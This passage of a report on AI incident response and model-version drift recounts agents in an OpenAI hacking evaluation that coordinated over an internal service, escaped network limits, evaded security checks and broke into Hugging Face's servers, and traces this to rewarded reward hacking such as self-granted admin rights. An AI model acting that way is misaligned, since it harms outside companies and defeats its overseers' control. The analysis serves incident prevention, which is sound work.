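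| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the alert to the break-in | OpenAI informed Hugging Face, blocked the evaluation and cut network access |
| 21 July | None needed | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI recognised that its agents were probably responsible about nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after the observation in May. Hugging Face's announcement and investigation helped OpenAI make the connection.

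Once it had done so, the first containment measures took less than a day. Stopping the models took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the model family by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found one more checkpoint from the same family still in use, which a complete list of running checkpoints would have helped it find sooner.

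The advice of 27 June may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight, because the evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability and signs of hacking could have suggested that the test was working. But the responders had already found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board and a route through the network. On a severity scale based on behaviour, that would have been serious enough to stop the run, whatever the damage so far.

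Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know it existed.

The restart was another missed opportunity. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses its staff had found, and on 7 July it resumed its hacking evaluations. The next day, the agents reached the internet again by another route. The repairs had changed the service but not the models or the tasks that led them to look for a way out. Before a full restart, OpenAI could have run a few agents on the same tasks under close observation to see whether they still tried to leave. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

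### What OpenAI traced to training

After the incident, OpenAI searched the written reasoning and actions from millions of the models' attempts at tasks, including attempts made during training. It found that the models had earned rewards for getting round the intended task. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy it and was rewarded. Another had to give a post on a simulated social network a particular time, although the site offered no way to do this. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was also rewarded.

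Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the attack. In one of those runs, the agents also became more likely to probe the systems around them. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, increased sharply. OpenAI believes the messages began as a side effect of training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents was useful.

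Impossible tasks seem to have contributed too. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dividing each group's share of the discussed tasks by its number of tasks gives

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47,$$

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Impossibility may not be the whole explanation. Agents also joined the message board more often when they had more room to reason, and they may well have spent longer on the unsolved tasks.

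This is good circumstantial evidence that faulty tasks and rewards encouraged the behaviour. A stronger test would repeat part of the training without those tasks and rewards. Anthropic's experiment makes the explanation more plausible, because training in 80 environments that allowed cheating led a different model to attack other companies' systems in simulations. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of events. The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's review found several parts of it in ordinary training.

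### New rules for stopping

In its August report, OpenAI said it would add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident response plan. The protocol will set severity levels for behaviour such as trying to cross a boundary, coordinating with other agents without permission or getting round another company's security. It will also specify which teams must take part and who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected companies or approve a restart.

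In June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. The most important change is that, under the 30-minute rule, they now need a reason to continue after one of the most serious alerts. Staff who receive such an alert can end the experiment themselves, and OpenAI was working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answered it. For reinforcement learning, OpenAI planned separate thresholds for stopping immediately, making a repair during the run, and making a repair before the next run.

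OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment after learning what to look for. An alert is also not enough by itself, as the one on 27 June showed.

Another agent escaped on 20 September, testing the new arrangements. The automatic stop failed, but staff ended the run two and a half hours after the alert, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. In June the agents had carried on for about a week after the alert, until the shared service failed. The incidents and their warnings differed, so comparing them can't establish how much the new rules helped.

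### Exercises and untested plans

Organisations can look for such weaknesses before an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussing an imaginary incident every quarter, with a different scenario each time and staff from several departments. It also recommends simulated attacks and hands-on drills that measure response times. After a real incident, it recommends holding a review within one to two weeks.

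One useful drill for a developer is to call the on-call engineer on a Saturday night, report that an agent in a practice run is getting round a network restriction, and time how long the engineer takes to stop the run. This tests whether the engineer knows they are allowed to stop it and whether the software does stop it. Such a drill might have revealed the fault in OpenAI's automatic stop before September.

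Ten quarterly exercises take two and a half years, and if responders succeed in eight, the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Short drills can provide more data on individual steps, such as revoking an agent's credentials, but they are less realistic. The break-out tests that OpenAI ran before it resumed training in October were a good way to find weaknesses in its defences, but they didn't show how staff would react to an escape.

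*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among possible security projects. Gekker and colleagues describe current practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised, especially for model theft and misaligned behaviour. They list exercises and standard playbooks as work still to do, and want studies and exercises to validate the playbooks before companies adopt them widely. They disclose that some of them work for companies that sell AI security services, and independent reviewers examined the paper for bias.

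Developers' public policies give only limited information about how well prepared they are for incidents. At the end of 2024, Tech Policy Press found no clear, detailed plan for handling incidents after release in the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2026, Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the policies of 11 developers, and about half indicated a dedicated framework for responding to incidents. OpenAI's policy mentioned a response plan but gave no operational details. The two reviews used different criteria, so they can't show whether preparation has improved, and companies may have internal plans that they don't publish.

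Responsibilities are also unclear when several companies are involved. Gekker and colleagues want plans to specify how developers and deployers hand incidents over to each other. A deployer can disable its own application, but only the developer can freeze training or restore an earlier checkpoint. The airline therefore needs a contact at its supplier who can make those decisions outside office hours. The Coalition for Secure AI advises putting such responsibilities into the contract.

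Other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. If someone at OpenAI had filed a near-miss report in late May, the leaders of incident response could have learned about the message board more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

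## What deployers, investigators and regulators can learn and do

The airline in the invented example found out about the faulty model version from its own assistant's answers, a week after the release. A deployer can choose which model version to use, test the next one before switching, and watch for unannounced changes, though it can't inspect its supplier's weights or training records. Investigators and regulators can do all of this too, and the law entitles them to some information that developers would otherwise keep private.

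### Dated versions and moving aliases

A deployer's software names a model in every request. The name may be an alias, such as "gpt-4o", which the provider can point at a newer version at any time, or a dated name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which should always mean the same version. Engineers call using a fixed name "pinning". *LLM Code Smells* (2026) treats using a bare alias as a programming fault, because the application's behaviour can then change without any change to its code. If the airline had pinned the February version, the release of 2 March would not have affected its customers until the airline chose to switch.

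*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compared the public documentation of nine developers that sell access to their models. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented how to pin a version, and only two listed the versions their aliases currently pointed to. Google's alias for Gemini on its Vertex AI service always points to the latest stable model. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Anthropic's convenience aliases also move to new versions, but since the Claude 4.6 generation some of its undated names refer to fixed versions. Deployers have to check the documentation because the form of a name doesn't show whether it refers to a fixed version.

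Pinning a model prevents its unexpected replacement, but the provider can still change filters, hardware and serving software. Anthropic's serving bugs of 2025, for example, could affect a customer who had pinned Claude Sonnet 4. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses the term version drift for cases where the model stays the same but the provider changes how it delivers it, and product drift for cases where the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed doesn't prevent version drift either, since this only reduces random variation in the answers.

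### Retirement dates

A pinned version of a hosted model works only until the provider retires it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) points out that every request fails from the shutdown date. An engineer who relies on an old software library, by contrast, can keep a copy and postpone the upgrade for years.

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It emails customers who use the model through its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them. OpenAI classes a model as active, deprecated (still working, with its retirement announced) or shut down. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI announced on 2 June 2026 that it would remove three image models on 1 December, giving customers six months' notice. One was "chatgpt-image-latest", so even a name that sounds permanent can be removed. In a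 forum thread called *Clarification needed*, a customer asked whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" would still work after OpenAI shut down the dated version, and which model it would then refer to.

The same model can have different retirement dates at different hosts. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic had retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Moving to another host can give a deployer more time, but the deployer should test the model there first, because a host may add its own filters, as Microsoft's Azure does by default for OpenAI's models.

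Deployers also can't compare a retired version with other versions by running new tests. Once the February version is gone, the airline can't ask it the 200 refund questions again, so the airline should save a set of answers while that version is still available.

### Testing the next version and the fallback

A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases to find any that used to work but now fail. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio uses such tests when it moves to a new model version.

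1. Engineers run a set of test tasks on the new version and list the failures.
2. They rewrite the prompts for the failed tasks, with the help of a guide to patterns that worked before.
3. They repeat this until every task passes.
4. They run wider tests on the product's current workload. If these uncover new failures, they add them to the test set and start again.

Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, so a company that starts without tests could use up an entire 60-day notice period. This procedure cut Tursio's migration time to a couple of weeks.

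The tests should check the form of an answer as well as its content. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some Claude versions added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, and that one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Such answers may make sense to a person but still crash the program that receives them. The paper also reports that a database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 on one day and failed one the next, and suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause. One failure is weak evidence of such a change, and ten runs on each day would have been more informative.

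The deployer should also run these tests on its fallback model, which takes over if the main model fails, and repeat them whenever a prompt changes. The fallback needs a later retirement date than the main model.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A deployer who suspects an unannounced change can test for one statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, comparing reference answers with answers from the API to test whether both sets could have come from the same model with the same settings. The reference answers can be generated from the published weights if the model is open-weight, but they must have been saved earlier if it is closed.

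1. The tester chooses prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages.
2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from the reference and ten from the API, with the same settings.
3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. "Refunds are not available" and "Refunds are usually available" match at three of four positions, if each word is one token.
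4. The program averages these counts for pairs within the reference set $P$, pairs within the API set $Q$, and pairs with one answer from each. With $k$ for the number of matches, the distance between the sets is

$$D = \overline{k(P, P')} + \overline{k(Q, Q')} - 2\,\overline{k(P, Q)}.$$

5. The program shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates $D$, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which $D$ is at least as large as the real value.

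Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two API answers match at 13, and a reference answer and an API answer match at 11. Then $D = 12 + 13 - 2 \times 11 = 3$. If nothing had changed, mixed pairs would match about as often as the others, and $D$ would be near zero. If $D$ reaches 3 in only four of 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is 0.004, and the tester can be fairly confident that the two sets differ.

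In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test caught a median of 77.4% of the compressed or watermarked models. It could also detect that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code by examining how the model continued Wikipedia text. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 public endpoints (an endpoint is one model as one provider serves it) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test.

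Those results describe endpoints from two years ago, and later work gives reasons for caution about the method. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time, so an endpoint that passes may still be compressed. It also found large distances between copies of the same model at reputable providers, apparently because their serving software differed, so an endpoint may fail even though it is serving the right weights. An endpoint that differs also isn't necessarily worse. In the 2024 audits, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their scores on a coding test.

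### Cheaper ways to watch an endpoint

The two-sample test is cheap to run once but expensive to run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by using log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. Some APIs return these for the most likely tokens. The monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and repeats the request several times, because the numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed. It then averages each token's log probability in an earlier and a later period and calculates

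$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i^{\text{earlier}} - \bar a_i^{\text{later}}\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens that appeared. A change to the weights usually shifts these numbers, whatever the change was for. In experiments on small models, the method could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, although adapters were harder to detect. Monitoring one endpoint every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the two-sample test.

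A monitor that runs every hour needs a strict threshold. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, 8,760 tests a year would produce about 438 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 real endpoints for more than four months and counted a change only if $S$ rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and was also large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which also made up most of the sample. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply, so nobody outside these companies knows how many of the alarms were right.

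Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. A newer method needs only the output tokens. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts after which two tokens are tied for first place. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by $\Delta$, and no others matter, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability

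$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}.$$

At a tie, $p$ is 0.5 at any temperature $T$. Suppose an update changes $\Delta$ from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, $p$ rises to only 0.5025, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, $p$ rises to 0.99995, and the model gives the same token almost every time. The monitor sends five such prompts three times each. If all five were still tied, the chance of getting three identical answers to every prompt would be $(1/4)^5$, or about 0.1%.

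The method found usable prompts for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, it detected lasting changes on eight. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. There is no such direct evidence for the other seven.

Deployers can use an alarm from any of these monitors to decide when to rerun the regression tests, but not to find out what changed, such as whether it was the weights or the serving software. Providers could also recognise the monitors' unusual requests and treat them differently. They can also make monitoring more expensive without intending to, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter.

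### Whether GPT-4 got worse in 2023

A detected change can easily be mistaken for a loss of ability, as a dispute over GPT-4 showed in 2023. Many users believed that the model had deteriorated, and a comparison of its March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. It also made more formatting mistakes in code and answered fewer sensitive questions. But it improved on questions that required several steps of research, and GPT-3.5 got much better at identifying primes.

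The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study had confused behaviour with capability. Its original maths test contained only prime numbers. A model that always answers "prime" gets full marks on such a test, and one that always answers "not prime" gets none, although neither can recognise a prime. The June version may only have changed its usual guess. Similarly, if a program rejects a model's code because of extra formatting around it, the model hasn't necessarily become worse at programming.

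Both sides had a point. The behaviour had changed, which was a real problem for a deployer whose software expected bare code. But the repair depends on which explanation is right. If a different prompt or a little extra processing brings back the old results, the model still has the ability and the deployer can fix the product in an afternoon. If several prompts and worked examples all fail, the deployer probably needs a different model.

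The study compared two versions that OpenAI had released under different dates, so it isn't evidence of secret changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) highlights the study's useful control, in which repeating the questions to the same version produced different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. A measured change has to exceed that background rate to support a claim of drift. The 2026 paper also describes a test by Kirgis and colleagues of ChatGPT-5 under a single API name that OpenAI could point at updated versions. Between two sessions two months apart, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

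### Safety reports that outsiders can't match to a model

Regulators and customers often rely on a developer's published safety evaluation, so they need to know that the developer is serving the model it evaluated. Seven of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the evaluated and served models were the same. The safety document for GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the document doesn't connect them. Anthropic came closest by naming the fixed version it had tested, but customers still had to trust that the API returned that version with the same prompt and filters.

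The host Replicate shows that stronger evidence is possible. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old deployments available, so a tester can later return to exactly the same one. Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

Contracts can make independent testing harder. Six of the nine developers restricted benchmarking in their terms, either directly or through clauses about competing products that might cover it. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith testing for research and audits. One rater assigned their scores, and a second researcher checked the evidence. The scores cover only public information, and a developer may well share more with large customers under contract.

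### What developers must report

The main reporting duties apply to developers of the most capable models and to suppliers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices.

| Rule | Recipient | Deadline | What the report covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | National authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The serious incident; the supplier must also investigate and correct it |
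| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | The serious incident and possible corrective measures |
| EU code of practice (for Article 55) | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days for a first report | The model involved, the chain of events, the root cause and the response |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |
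| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The date, why the incident qualifies, and a short description |

The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The dates in older guides no longer apply, and the Article 73 deadlines will probably matter little before the new ones. The Article 55 duties have applied since August 2025. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

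None of these rules clearly requires a developer to identify the exact checkpoint. The code of practice comes closest because it covers the model, the cause and the response, but developers sign it voluntarily, and "the model" could be a name used for several sets of weights. A report under California's rules can be complete without a version, a cause or a fix. Ezell and colleagues pointed out in 2025, when the code was still a draft, that the EU had not explained how a developer should carry out a root-cause analysis or what information to use.

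The rules also leave out most of the failures responders handle. The EU's cover only serious harm that has already happened or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The airline's false promises would probably not qualify, and ChatGPT's goblins certainly would not. California defines harm more narrowly, but Sidhu and colleagues note that its clause on deception that materially increases catastrophic risk can make an event reportable before anyone gets hurt. The clause excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. New York's final law uses the same definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

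### Models that only the developer uses

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in the EU's rules. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the duties in Article 55 begin when a developer places a model on the market, and the main model behind the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released. On this reading, OpenAI would have had no duty under Article 55 to report what that model did, even though the agents ran code on 41 of another company's production servers. This is a journalist's interpretation, and a regulator could argue that released models also took part.

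SB 53 covers internal use, and an incident report has to mention it. But to be reportable, the attack would still have to fit one of California's categories. It caused no known deaths or injuries, so the most likely category is deception. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. It is arguable whether that materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether to report the attack.

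For models that can cause harm before release, a rule based on what the model can access would work better than one based on whether customers can buy it. A released model that only answers questions about train times probably can't harm outsiders, but an internal agent with internet access can do so on its first day of training.

### What investigators can obtain

Aviation investigators look for a chain of causes. One common method covers the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, the supervision, and the organisation's decisions. Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to AI agents, looking for faults in how the developer built the system, in the situation where the agent worked, and in how the agent perceived, understood, decided or acted. An investigator needs different evidence for each of these. For instance, training records may reveal a badly designed reward, while the agent's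 logs may show that it never saw an error message.

Public incident databases seldom contain such evidence, because they depend on press reports and voluntary submissions, but they are useful for finding similar failures elsewhere. A deployer can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which may be the only way for other companies to learn about a failure that no law requires anyone to report.

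Investigators need the developer's cooperation or legal powers to get evidence. METR and Redwood had the technical skills, but they could examine OpenAI's systems only because OpenAI let them. Alabama's attorney general used a subpoena, and 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents. A subpoena doesn't require the company's consent, but the lawyers who write it have to know which records to ask for. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents about a general-purpose model and access to the model itself. The power to demand access is the most useful of these for tracing a learned fault, if the developer has kept the relevant version in working order.

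### Arguments for and against wider disclosure

The first reason to tell outsiders more is to help them learn from failures. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the signs of an incident are often spread across developers, cloud hosts and deployers, and no single company sees them all. If ten airlines use the same model, each may notice a few odd refund promises and blame its own prompt. A notice from the developer would keep all ten from repeating the same investigation. The other main reason is accountability. A developer that alone decides which failures count as serious has an incentive to classify few of them that way. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish agents' traces, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did.

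The security objection to publishing details is strongest while a flaw remains unfixed. Anyone who reads how agents escaped a sandbox, or which prompt defeats a filter, can use that information to do it again. The standard practice in computer security is to first tell the people who can fix the flaw, then publish the details once it is fixed. This works less well for open-weight models, because old copies never receive the fix.

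Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold datasets and the exact design of rewards, but a poor one for hiding that something changed. OpenAI explained how rewards had contributed to GPT-4o's flattery and to the goblins without publishing its training data. Privacy is a serious obstacle to Delangue's proposal in particular, because agents' traces can contain customers' emails, passwords and files. Even with names removed, the remaining details can identify a person.

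Wider disclosure could also discourage companies from looking for problems. If every internal warning led to a public report, a cautious manager might prefer fewer monitors. Letting companies report near misses confidentially, and publishing only the lessons, would reduce this risk. Developers also change prompts and settings so often that a duty to announce every change would make the important ones hard to find.

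Abraham and Bucknall suggest that a developer's duty should depend on the kind of change. A large shift in ability or in refusals would require a new safety evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a new prompt, filter or routing rule would require a log entry. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. A developer could also learn to keep its scores steady on a known set of test questions while other behaviour changed. Rotating the questions, or letting trusted testers use secret ones, would make that harder.

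The objections are weak when applied to a short notice that gives the affected version, the dates, the symptom and whether a repair is available. The airline's supplier, for example, would state that the version released on 2 March may promise refunds on non-refundable tickets, and that the 6 April version corrects this. The notice would not reveal any customer's conversation or how the supplier designs its rewards, but every other airline using the same model could search its logs for those five weeks and contact the customers who were falsely promised refunds.
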